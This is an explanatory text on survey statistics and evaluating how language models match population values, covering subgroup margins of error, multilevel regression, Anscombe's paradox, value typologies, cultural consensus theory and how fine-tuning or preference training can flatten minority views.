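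Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents. They gave graduates more weight in countries where graduates were a smaller share than in the whole sample, and adjusted for the other traits in the same way, until every country had roughly the same social make-up. If make-up explained the gaps between countries, their averages should have moved closer together.

Adjusting for people's recorded traits barely brought the country averages closer together. Their standard deviation fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest relative drop was 15%, for Mistral Large, and the drop was under 9% for the other nine models. Most of the difference between countries is therefore between people with similar recorded traits, such as Swedish and Bulgarian graduates. Some trait the survey did not record could explain more.

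Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict individual respondents' alignment scores from country, traits or both. They tested the predictions on respondents they had not used to fit the statistical model.

| Information used | Variance in alignment scores explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| All 15 traits | Roughly as much as country alone, or less |
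| Country and traits | 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variance for the eight models between the two extremes. Country and traits together explained much more than either did alone, so each contains information that the other lacks. But more than half of the variance remained unexplained for every model.

Interactions let the effect of one trait depend on another trait or on the country. Adding them improved the predictions of nine of the ten models very little. Education, for example, seems to have had a similar effect in most of the countries.

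### Variance in scores is not variance in values

These percentages describe how far people are from a model, not from each other. Suppose everyone in one country answers 1 on a five-point scale, everyone in another answers 5, and a model answers 3. Country explains all the variance in people's answers. But every person is two steps from the model and has a score of 0.60, so the scores have no variance for country to explain.

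Country explained almost four times as much of the variance for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Mistral Large, although the respondents and their answers were the same. The figures therefore depend on the model and cannot be compared with the intraclass correlations that Fischer and Schwartz and other researchers calculated from people's own values. The figures also come from averages over many questions, which makes scores easier to predict.

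The results also depend on the choice of questions. When Wightman and colleagues used only the survey's 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, in absolute terms and compared with the 15 traits. Country remained far ahead of the traits only for Claude Opus 4.6.

The full set also includes questions about trust, European unification, homosexuality and climate change, and the answers may reflect a country's politics and media. But leaving such questions out can hide disagreement. Two people can both care about fairness and still want opposite laws, and they would look alike on a score that covers only abstract values. A claim that country matters more or less than social traits is incomplete without the list of questions it is based on.

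### A high score for the middle answer

The average score over all respondents ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708), were also the two that tended to choose the midpoint of the scale. This is expected because the score is based on absolute error. The best single prediction under that measure is the median, which is often near the middle of the scale in a divided population.

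Imagine a population spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options. A model that always answers 5 is on average 2.7 steps from a respondent and scores

1 − 2.73 / 11 ≈ 0.75.

A model that always answers 0 or always answers 10 is 5 steps away on average and scores 0.55. The first model scores much better without containing any information about the population. Europeans' real answers are spread less evenly, so 0.75 is only a rough benchmark.

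If a model always chooses the midpoint, its alignment with a person depends only on how extreme that person's answers are, not on which side they fall. A group could then get a low score because its members tend to choose the ends of the scale. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and found that it did not explain their main results, although it may have contributed to some of the gaps, especially for the two models that favour the midpoint.

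DeepSeek V4 gave an answer other than its most common one about a quarter of the time. When the researchers accounted for this variation, the differences between groups remained, but the absolute scores varied considerably.

### What finer groups cost

A national sample of 1,000 may include 80 members of a minority. Even if they are a simple random sample of that minority, the margin of error for a share near one half is

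1.96 × √(0.25 / 80) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the whole sample.

Weighting and clustering make the margin wider. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of 4 points for a national sample of 1,001 American adults. If weighting and clustering widened the margin by the same proportion in a group of 80, it would be about 14 points. Splitting the group again soon makes the figures useless. If 8 of the 80 are women under 30, the margin for those women is 35 points before any weighting. To describe the whole minority as precisely as the nation, a pollster would need to interview 1,000 of its members, either by conducting 12,500 national interviews or by taking a special sample of the group.

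The margin of error for a difference between two groups is larger than the margin for either group's own share. For the difference between Nigerian Muslims and Christians, it is about 6 points, or 9 with the national survey's design effect. The observed gap on divorce is 12 points, so it is probably real, but a gap of 7 would have been doubtful. If an analyst compares many groups, some will stand out by chance. Among 60 groups with no real differences, about three would fall outside their 95% margins.

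A language model can also seem less accurate than it is when the survey sample for a group is small. Suppose a group's true answers on divorce match the national Nigerian ones, and a model gives exactly those shares. In a survey of 80 group members, chance would still move about 7% of answers from one option to another, compared with about 3% in the national survey. A study that compares answer distributions could therefore report that a model represents a minority less accurately, even if only the sample size differs. Wightman and colleagues' scores avoid this bias because they average over individuals, but a small group's average is still less certain.

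More respondents help only up to a point. If each of the 15 traits had just two categories, there would be

2¹⁵ = 32,768

combinations. The 50,116 respondents would come to about 1.5 per combination, even before anyone divided them by country.

### Borrowing information from similar people

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) produces estimates for groups too small to analyse alone. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed it in 1997, and pollsters now use it to estimate opinion in single states or constituencies from national surveys.

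The first stage is a regression, a model that predicts each respondent's answer from their traits. If p is the probability that a person calls divorce unacceptable, a simple version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = base level + age effect + education effect + religion effect + region effect.

A survey might include only three young Muslim graduates from the north of Nigeria. The regression estimates the age effect from all young respondents, the religion effect from all Muslims, and so on, then adds these effects to predict what people in that group think.

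The regression is multilevel because it also estimates how much groups tend to differ, and uses this to decide how far to trust each group's own data. On the percentage scale, the result is approximately

estimate = k × group's own share + (1 − k) × prediction from its traits,

with

k = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s² is the sampling variance of the group's own share, and τ² is the variance of groups' true shares around their predictions. A large group has a small s², so k is close to 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the group's own data. The estimate for a tiny group stays close to the prediction.

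Suppose that 60% of the 80 minority respondents call an act wrong, and the regression predicts 50% for people with their traits. The sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 80, or 0.0030. If groups usually differ from their predictions by about 5 points, τ² is 0.0025, so k is about 0.45 and the estimate is

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 50% = 54.5%.

The estimate would be 50.8% with 8 respondents instead of 80, and 58.9% with 800. If the assumptions are right, the margin of error for the group of 80 falls from about 11 points to about 7.

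The second stage, poststratification, applies the mixture formula with population counts as weights. Suppose the sample contained equal numbers of people from four groups, and the regression produced these estimates.

| Group | Share of the population | Estimated share who say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no degree | 20% | 50% |
| Young, degree | 20% | 30% |
| Older, no degree | 45% | 70% |
| Older, degree | 15% | 50% |

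The national estimate is

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.55,

while the plain average of the four groups would be 0.50. The correction matters because the sample had too few older people without degrees. The same calculation works for any region whose make-up is known, even if few people there took part in the survey.

The method assumes, among other things, that people who answered the survey think like people with the same traits who did not. If religious young men refuse interviews more often than other young men, and the model leaves out religion, reweighting by age and gender will not correct the result.

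The method also requires counts of people with each combination of traits, usually from a census. Nigeria's 2006 census did not record religion, so an analyst using religion there would have to estimate the counts from other surveys, and the errors in those surveys would carry over.

The simple regression above also assumes that effects are additive, so that having a degree changes the log-odds by the same amount for Christians and Muslims. Wightman and colleagues found that interactions added little, which is mildly encouraging, but they studied Europeans' distance from language models, not opinions on divorce. Analysts can add interactions, though each one needs more data.

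The most serious problem for describing minorities is that the method pulls the estimate towards the regression's prediction. If the true share in the group of 80 is 60%, the method will report 54.5% on average, which removes more than half of the group's difference from the prediction. This makes estimates more accurate on average over many groups, but partly by making them less accurate for small groups with unusual views. A special sample of such a group avoids this problem but costs more.

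### A subgroup's majority is still only a majority

Replacing "Nigerians reject divorce" with "Nigerian Christians reject divorce" repeats the mistake on a smaller scale. The second statement leaves out 49% of Christians, a larger minority than the first did.

Most disagreement usually remains within subgroups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size are strongly opposed on a yes-or-no question, with 80% of one and 20% of the other saying yes. The variance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, out of a national total of 0.25, so 64% of the variance is within the groups. The within-party share is even higher for faith, the value on which American parties differed most in Gallup's survey. If Republicans, independents and Democrats were each a third of adults, party would account for only about 12% of the variance in who names faith as a top value.

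The parties are also divided internally. Pew Research Center's political typology sorts Americans by their answers to many questions instead of by party. A single summary of conservative Republicans would hide the difference between two of its groups, No Apologies Right and Faith First Conservatives (Pew Research Center, 2026). Both consist mainly of conservative Republicans who firmly support President Trump, but the first takes harder positions on most issues, while the second stands out more on religion, morality and social tradition.

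However, the objection is to verdicts, not to subgroups. If an analyst publishes the full distribution of answers for each group, the mixture formula gives the national distribution, so the breakdown loses nothing. The formula fails with only the verdicts, because combining "unacceptable" for Christians with "unacceptable" for Muslims would suggest that all Nigerians reject divorce.

Using a group's figure to guess what one of its members thinks risks stereotyping. A chatbot that assumed every Nigerian Muslim considers divorce unacceptable would be wrong about 37% of them. Republicans named faith as a top value far more often than Democrats did, but more than half of Republicans did not name it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using demographic labels to define a population and check a model against it, not to assume that a group has a standard view. They also warn that a model can react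 strongly to a label and exaggerate differences between groups, especially when a user asks it to answer as a member of one. National figures may not reveal this, because exaggerations in opposite directions cancel out.

### Who chooses the groups

An analyst can break down results only by traits the survey recorded, and chooses which of those to show. Using Wightman and colleagues' data, one analyst could split respondents by gender, find a gap of 0.01 and report that the models treat everyone much alike, while another could split them by religion and find a gap five times as large. In Gallup's survey, 76% of Americans who attend religious services weekly named faith as a top value, compared with 48% of Republicans, so a table by party alone would miss the group that cares about it most.

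Results also depend on how categories are drawn. "Muslim" in the European data covers people in 30 countries, and a Muslim in Bulgaria and one in Sweden may not have similar views. Wightman and colleagues left out respondents who gave their gender as "other" because there were so few of them. This is statistically reasonable, but excluding groups for their size makes the smallest ones the least likely to appear in the results.

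Researchers could reduce their influence by announcing the groups before they look at the answers, or by asking the people concerned which distinctions matter to them. Wightman and colleagues cite a long-standing criticism that research categories are invented and may mainly serve their inventors. They suggest that future studies try categories based on people's situations and purposes. These might describe people better, but few censuses count them, so analysts could not easily weight the results to match a population.

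Some minorities have no recorded trait in common. Suppose that 20% of a country holds an unusual combination of views and is spread evenly across every age, income level, religion and region. Each subgroup would then have the same distribution of answers as the country, so no breakdown by those traits would reveal this minority.

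## Looking at answers to several questions together

An analyst who compares each person's answers to several questions can find a minority whose members share no recorded trait. Most published results treat each question separately. The summary of the answers to each question can then be correct even if nobody in the country holds all of the summarised views together.

### Correct verdicts that describe nobody

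Suppose that a country consists of three blocs of equal size, and a survey asks whether divorce, gambling and drinking alcohol are acceptable.

| | Divorce | Gambling | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority verdict | Yes (67%) | Yes (67%) | Yes (67%) |

A list of verdicts would show a country that accepts all three, although each person in it accepts only two. The list is still a fair guide to individuals, because it matches each person's answers to two of the three questions.

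In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a worse case, now called Anscombe's paradox. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines it as one where more than half of the voters disagree with the majority on more than half of the topics. This can happen with only five people.

| | Divorce | Gambling | Alcohol | Verdicts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
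| Cem | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Dia | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Eli | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority verdict | Yes (60%) | Yes (60%) | Yes (60%) | |

Ada, Ben and Cem make up 60% of the group, and each of them disagrees with the majority on two of the three questions. If the five had to choose between "yes" to everything and "no" to everything, these three would prefer "no", because it matches two of their answers instead of one. "No" to everything would win by three votes to two, even though the majority answers "yes" to each question.

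Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker group this with other aggregation paradoxes, in which the parts do not add up to the whole. Dia and Eli are in the majority every time, and the other three take turns joining them.

### When the paradox cannot happen

Wagner (1983) proved in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities, averaged across the questions, include at least three quarters of the voters. The proof counts the same disagreements in two ways.

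Suppose N people answer K questions, which makes N × K answers. Call an answer a disagreement if it differs from the majority verdict on its question. If the majorities average a share m, then counting question by question gives

disagreements = (1 − m) × N × K,

which is at most ¼ × N × K when m is at least ¾.

Now count person by person. If the paradox occurred, more than N/2 people would each disagree on more than K/2 questions. Those people alone would produce more than

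N/2 × K/2 = ¼ × N × K

disagreements. This contradicts the first count, so the paradox cannot occur.

In the group of five, six of the 15 answers (40%) are disagreements, well above the rule's limit of 25%, and all six come from Ada, Ben and Cem. In the country with three blocs, a third of the answers are disagreements, which is also above the limit, but there is no paradox because each person has exactly one disagreement. The paradox is therefore possible but not certain when majorities are below three quarters.

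Wagner's follow-up, *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*, gives a general version. For any α and β between 0 and 1, if the majorities average at least 1 − αβ, then at most a share β of the people can disagree with more than a share α of the verdicts. Setting both to one half gives the rule of three quarters. An analyst who wants a guarantee that no more than 10% of people disagree with most of the verdicts needs majorities that average

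1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) extends the rule to voters who care more about some issues than others. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) gives another safe condition, which is that any two voters differ on less than about 41.4% of the issues. A small committee may meet this condition, but a sample of 1,000 people is unlikely to, because some pair will almost always differ on more issues than that.

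The proof also works for questions with more than two options, if every answer other than the most common one counts as a disagreement. Pew's 2025 survey does not meet the 75% condition overall. No answer reached 50% in 88 of its 224 results, and only seven results had an answer that reached 90%. Even if every result had been as high as these limits allow, the average would be just under 75%. The rule therefore does not apply in at least some of the 25 countries, so most people there could disagree with most of the verdicts about them, and checking whether they do would require each person's answers.

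### Majorities that contradict each other

Verdicts can also be inconsistent with one another. Imagine that three people consider three statements about divorce and the law.

| | Divorce is wrong | The law should forbid whatever is wrong | The law should forbid divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority verdict | Yes | Yes | No |

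Each person's answers are consistent. Ben thinks the law should allow some wrongs, and Cem sees nothing wrong with divorce. But the majority's answers contradict one another, because most of the group holds that divorce is wrong, that the law should forbid whatever is wrong, and that the law should not forbid divorce. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

No consistent person could hold all three of these majority views, although someone could have held the majority's views in the example with three blocs. A larger sample would not remove the inconsistency, because all three verdicts are accurate. "The country's view" of divorce law would also be hard to explain, since the majority's reasons support a ban but the majority opposes one.

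People often give one survey answer because of another, even though the questions are seldom linked by strict logic. The reasons for an opinion are therefore hard to see when an analyst looks at it apart from the same person's other opinions.

### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distribution of a question is the share of people who chose each answer to it. The joint distribution of several questions is the share who gave each combination of answers. Pollsters usually publish marginal distributions, and an analyst cannot work out the joint distribution from them.

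In each of the following three invented countries, 60% reject divorce and 60% reject abortion.

| | Reject both | Reject only divorce | Reject only abortion | Reject neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dissenters | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Unconnected answers | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Different dissenters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

All three countries have the same marginal distributions. In the first, 60% of people match both verdicts, but in the last only 20% do. The correlation between the two answers is 1 in the first country, 0 in the second and about −0.67 in the last.

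The problem grows with the number of questions. If nine verdicts each have the support of 90% of a country, the dissenters could be a different 10% each time, and then only 10% of people would agree with all nine. If the answers were unconnected, the figure would be

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

So even large majorities on single questions do not guarantee that many people hold the whole set of majority views.

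Surveys record the joint distribution, because each respondent answers all the questions, but it is usually too large to use directly. Nine questions with three options each have 3⁹, or 19,683, possible combinations of answers, so a sample of 1,000 people would leave at least 94% of them without a respondent. Researchers therefore summarise the joint distribution, for example with correlations between pairs of questions or by sorting respondents into types.

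### Whether models reproduce the connections between answers

In January 2026 Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model that more closely matches people's answers to single questions also reproduces the correlations between answers to different questions. They used one small model, Phi-3 Mini, and tried to make it answer like ten groups in the World Values Survey: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people in the Middle East, liberals and conservatives.

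One of their methods was persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was fine-tuning, which trains a model further on selected text. For fine-tuning, they used OpinionGPT, a set of existing versions of the model. Its developers had trained each version on posts from Reddit forums where members of one group, such as Germans, answer questions.

On single questions, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the human distribution than the unaltered model's for all ten groups, and closer than those from persona prompting for eight of them.

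To measure the connections, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to 175 questions with ordered options. Any two questions have ten pairs of averages, one for each group. If the groups that care most about religion also accept divorce least, the correlation between those two questions is strongly negative. The researchers calculated this correlation for all 15,225 pairs of questions, once with human answers and once with the model's, and then calculated how closely the two sets of correlations matched. They repeated the test with the questions combined into 12 topics.

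| Compared with the human correlations | Single questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |

A score of 1 would be a perfect match. Two random halves of the human sample scored 0.999 against each other for questions and 0.997 for topics, so survey noise does not explain the low scores. Fine-tuning did better than persona prompting on single questions but scored worse here. However, its correlations were slightly closer to the human ones in absolute size, with a typical error of 0.638 compared with 0.679 for persona prompting. It is therefore uncertain which method did better here, but both were far from the human pattern.

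The test is narrower than its subject suggests because it correlates group averages, not individuals' answers. Suppose that liberals accept both divorce and gambling more than conservatives do. The two averages will rise and fall together across those groups, even if the liberals who accept divorce are mostly not the ones who accept gambling. The researchers could not test the model's answers at the level of individuals, because they asked it each question separately, so no simulated person answered all of them. For future work, they suggest letting each answer depend on the earlier ones. Libovický, who treated each conversation as one respondent, also found a poor match.

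The results show that a good match on single questions is not evidence of a good match on combinations of answers. They cover only one small model, so they leave open how well larger ones would do.

### Sorting people into value types

A value type is a set of people who resemble one another in their answers to many value questions, whatever their demographic traits. Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding such types. It assumes that a population consists of a certain number of hidden groups, called classes, each with its own probability of giving each answer. The share of people who give a particular combination of answers is then

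sum over all classes of (size of the class × probability of the first answer in that class × probability of the second × …).

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if answers to different questions are independent within each class, an assumption called local independence. All correlations between questions in the population must then come from differences between the classes.

Suppose that half of a population is permissive and says "yes" to each of three questions with probability 0.9, while the strict half does so with probability 0.1. Each question splits the country 50–50. But the share who say "yes" to all three is

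0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

compared with 0.125 if the answers were unconnected. The analysis works backwards from such patterns. It looks for the class sizes and probabilities that make the observed combinations most likely, then calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each class. Someone who answers "yes, yes, no" would do so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if permissive, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if strict. The probability that this person is permissive is

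0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9.

Magun and colleagues applied a version of this method to 61,299 respondents in 33 countries, most of whom the European Social Survey had interviewed in 2008 and 2009. The respondents had rated the survey's 21 descriptions of people on a six-point scale, and the researchers centred these ratings. They formed the types without regard to nationality, then counted how many respondents of each type lived in each country.

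They described the results using four broad categories from Schwartz's theory, which form two opposed pairs. Openness to change (independence, creativity, excitement) conflicts with conservation (security, obedience, tradition). Self-transcendence (care for other people and nature) conflicts with self-enhancement (success, wealth, power). The analysis produced six types, and the table gives each a descriptive name.

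| Value type | All | France | Germany | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and caring | 10% | 24% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Caring, slightly conservative | 15% | 36% | 22% | 4% | 2% |
| Caring, strongly conservative | 9% | 5% | 6% | 17% | 3% |
| Moderately caring and conservative | 23% | 13% | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Open and ambitious | 5% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Weak preferences | 38% | 20% | 24% | 41% | 67% |

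The "open and ambitious" type was the only one that, on average, put success and wealth above care for others. The largest type, with 38% of the population, gave all the descriptions similar ratings.

Every type was present in every country, though some were very small in some countries. The open and caring type and the caring, slightly conservative type together made up 45% of people in the Nordic countries and 41% in Western Europe, but only 16% in Mediterranean countries and 12% in post-communist ones. Their combined share correlated at 0.85 with national income per head. A French person and a Russian can therefore have the same value type, though it may be common in France and rare in Russia.

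Magun and colleagues measured each country's overall diversity as the probability that two random people belong to different types (fractionalization), divided by the highest value possible with six types. The rounded shares in the table give about 0.96 for Germany, 0.90 for France, 0.85 for Russia and 0.58 for Turkey. Diversity was higher in the Nordic countries and Western Europe, and correlated at 0.55 with income per head.

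Value types also reveal minorities that demographic breakdowns miss. Country, age, gender, education, type of settlement and family background together explained at most 16% of the variance in people's probability of belonging to any one type, so a table by age, education and country would largely fail to show the types. Age still mattered a lot for some types. With the other traits held equal, people over 70 were 24 percentage points more likely than teenagers to be of the caring, strongly conservative type.

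### A type that may partly be a way of answering

The largest type could be people who care about many things equally, or people who paid little attention to the questions. Magun and colleagues suspect that inattention played a part. People of this type spent an average of 63 minutes on the main questionnaire, while those of the caring, strongly conservative type, who had the most pronounced preferences, spent 73. This is weak evidence, because two other types spent only 65 minutes and the timing did not include the value questions.

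The suspicion affects the comparison between countries. In Turkey, 67% of respondents were of the weak-preference type, which is the main reason for the country's low diversity score. If many of them were answering quickly, Turks may disagree about values much more than the score suggests.

Centring cannot solve this problem, because it removes a person's tendency to give high or low ratings overall but not a tendency to give everything nearly the same rating. In *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014) therefore used uncentred ratings and added a separate term for response style to the statistical model. With 155,467 respondents from three rounds of the survey between 2008 and 2012, they found five types instead of six. People in the largest type, 26% to 29% of the population, had a moderate preference for conservation and care for others.

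Separate analyses of each round gave nearly the same five types, with profile correlations of 0.976 or more, even though the rounds had different respondents and partly different countries. However, the new method only partly supported the claim that every type exists in every country. The type that combined openness with care for others had a share close to zero in Kosovo, Romania, Russia, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. In the earlier analysis, the most similar type had a share of 1% or 2% in the five of these countries that took part, so the two analyses found similar shares but described them differently.

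### What the number of types depends on

In latent class analysis, the analyst has to choose the number of types. They run the analysis with two classes, three classes and so on, and use a criterion to decide when to stop. One option is a statistical test of whether an extra class significantly improves the fit. Others, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), reward a good fit and penalise complexity.

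These criteria can lead to very different numbers of classes. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021) analysed 41,293 respondents from a later round of the European Social Survey. The BIC kept improving up to 20 classes, the most they tried, while eight was the first stopping point under the significance test. They chose eight, partly because the extra types made sense in Schwartz's theory and helped predict attitudes. For demographic traits, five types were about as informative as eight.

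Schmidt and colleagues also found that they needed fewer types when they removed differences in response style, because some of the eight types differed mainly in how high people's ratings were or how strongly people expressed the same preferences. They consider it debatable whether to remove these differences, since a person who rates everything as important may mean it.

Sample size also affects the number of classes. Real answers are never perfectly independent within a class, and with tens of thousands of respondents even a slight dependence can justify adding another class. The method will also divide a population that has no natural groups. If people's values varied smoothly from very open to very conservative, it would still cut that range into sections, much as a table of incomes divides people into brackets.

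*Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes each European as a mixture of a few extreme profiles, which avoids drawing borders between classes. People resembling each extreme live in every EU member state. The finding that countries share the same kinds of people therefore does not depend on assigning each person to a single class.

Researchers can also fix the types in advance. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020), Witte and colleagues used the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, which places them on a circle with compatible values next to each other. They defined one ideal type for each value, with that value ranked first and the others ranked by their distance from it. They assigned each respondent to the type whose ranking correlated most strongly with the respondent's own answers, provided the correlation was at least 0.5.

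This makes the number of types independent of the sample, but many people fit none of them. About 30% of respondents had no correlation of 0.5 or higher with any type, and the share ranged from 18.7% in Sweden to 54% in Israel. Witte and colleagues describe these people's preferences as unsystematic. Their values could instead be coherent in ways the theory does not anticipate, and a high share of such people in a country might show that the theory fits poorly there.

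A statement such as "Europe has six value types" therefore depends partly on the method. It is safer to compare the share of people in each type between countries or years, as long as the analyst uses the same typology throughout and checks that the main differences also appear with a few more or fewer types.

### Testing for one shared answer key

Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, first tests whether a population shares one set of answers. The method is like reconstructing a lost answer key from students' exam papers. If the students all learned from the same key, those who know more of it will agree more with each other. Researchers can then use this agreement to infer both the key and how well each student knows it.

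In the simplest version, the agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, is the product of their competences, where competence is how well a person knows the key. Suppose that Ada and Ben have an agreement of 0.48, Ada and Cem 0.32, and Ben and Cem 0.24. Then

Ada's competence² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so her competence is 0.8. By the same reasoning Ben's is 0.6 and Cem's 0.4. An analyst can calculate this without knowing a single correct answer.

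With more people, the analyst looks for the set of competences that best reproduces all the agreements. This is a form of factor analysis, and the share of the variance that the first factor explains shows how well a single key fits. If a population has two camps with unrelated keys, one factor cannot account for the agreements, and the second factor will be large.

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to language models. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries and divided the questions into 12 domains, such as religion and economic values. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five have more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). For each country, they asked ten models the questions using six prompts, and treated each of the 60 sets of answers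 as one respondent.

They then estimated one answer key for the people and another for the models. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two keys match after rounding. The difference in variance is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the models minus the share it explains among the people. A positive difference means the models' answers agree with each other more than the people's do.

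| Domain | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Difference in variance, less diverse | Difference in variance, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Religion | 80% | 100% | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.150 | +0.202 |

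Pothugunta and Lalor name three patterns. In *consensus inflation*, which they found for corruption and religion, the models' key is mostly the same as the people's, but the models agree on it more strongly. In a *consensus gap*, the models agree with each other less than the people do. This happened for well-being, mainly in the less ethnically diverse countries. In a *heterogeneity gap*, which they found for science and technology, the models agree strongly on a key that mostly differs from the people's.

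Scoring only the match between the keys would have made the models look very good on religion, because it would have hidden that they understate disagreement. But the 60 sets of answers are less independent than answers from 60 people would be. They come from only ten models, five of them from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, and the same model will often answer similar prompts alike. This may explain some of the extra agreement, but it cannot explain why the models agreed less than people did on well-being.

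Pothugunta and Lalor also divided countries by ethnic diversity. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between the groups in how well the keys matched, and a clear difference in variance only for well-being.

A more basic problem is that they measured agreement by correlating people's answers across questions. If one person answers 1, 2 and 3 on three ten-point questions and another answers 8, 9 and 10, their answers correlate perfectly even though none of them match. Correlation also treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. If a domain mixes four-point and ten-point questions, almost everyone will give higher numbers on the ten-point questions, which makes people look more alike than they are unless the analyst rescales the answers first.

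Correlations can even make a deeply split population look united. Suppose half of a country gives exactly the opposite answers to the other half. One factor then explains all the variance, and people's scores on it are positive in one half and negative in the other. The published formula for competence drops the sign, so everyone gets the same high competence score. An analyst has to look at the signs to tell this country from one where everybody agrees.

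The key itself is an average of people's answers, weighted by competence. Suppose that 60% of a country answers 2 on a ten-point question and has a competence of 0.9, while 40% answers 9 and has a competence of 0.3. The plain average is 4.8, but the weighted one is

(0.6 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3.

The dissenters are 40% of the people but have only 18% of the weight. This weighting is useful in an exam, because students who often disagree with the others have probably made mistakes. It also makes sense for questions about local knowledge, such as what people in a village consider polite. But a person who accepts divorce in a country that mostly rejects it has not made a mistake. Pothugunta and Lalor themselves warn that a high competence score means a person's answers are close to the majority pattern, not that the person knows the culture better.

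## What language models reproduce when they are fitted to a country

A developer who wants a language model to answer as Nigerians would has four main options: naming the country in the prompt, describing individual Nigerians in the prompt, training the model on survey answers from Nigeria, or training it on pairs of replies marked to show which one Nigerians would prefer. Each can bring the model's answers closer to the country's average but can also cause flattening, meaning that the model's answers vary less than those of the people it should represent.

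A model can flatten differences within countries, between countries, or both. A model that answered "unacceptable" for every Nigerian and "acceptable" for every Swede would exaggerate the difference between the two countries and show no disagreement within either.

### Where each method loses variety

When a prompt asks for the single answer that someone from Nigeria would give, the best guess is the most common answer among Nigerians. For Pew's question about divorce, that is "unacceptable", which 55% chose. Only the probabilities that the model gives to the remaining options can reflect the other 45%. If the researcher sets the temperature to zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so its answers leave out the 45%.

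In persona prompting, a researcher asks a model the same question many times, each time describing a different person. How much the answers vary depends on how well the descriptions predict people's answers. If the descriptions mention only religion, even a perfectly informed model at a temperature of zero would answer "unacceptable" for every Christian and Muslim persona, because that was the most common answer in both groups. Adding other traits helps only as far as those traits predict values, and in the study by Magun and colleagues they predicted people's value types poorly.

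Fine-tuning on survey answers should do better in principle, because the usual training penalty is the logarithmic score, and a model does best on it by predicting the full distribution. The trained model could therefore still reflect the 45%, but at a temperature of zero its answers would leave them out.

Preference training can shrink a minority even at a normal temperature. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. If a share p of people prefer reply A to reply B, training that ran to its optimum would give

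odds of A over B after training = odds before × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β),

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting behaviour. A common setting is 0.1. If 55% prefer A and the odds were even before training, the new odds are

(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4,

so the model would give reply A 88% of the time. If 60% prefer A, it would do so 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pulls towards the majority even though every person's preference counts equally.

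### Higher alignment with fewer different answers

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, September 2026) measured how fine-tuning on survey answers affects the variety of models' answers. The researchers took six small open models and 31 questions from the World Values Survey, trained the models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, and tested them on 80 other respondents per country. Each prompt described one respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the researchers compared the model's answer with that person's real one.

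For questions with ordered options, the similarity of two answers was

1 − distance between the answers / (number of options − 1).

For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. The alignment score is the average similarity between the model's answers and people's, multiplied by 100. The diversity score is 100 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for personas from different countries.

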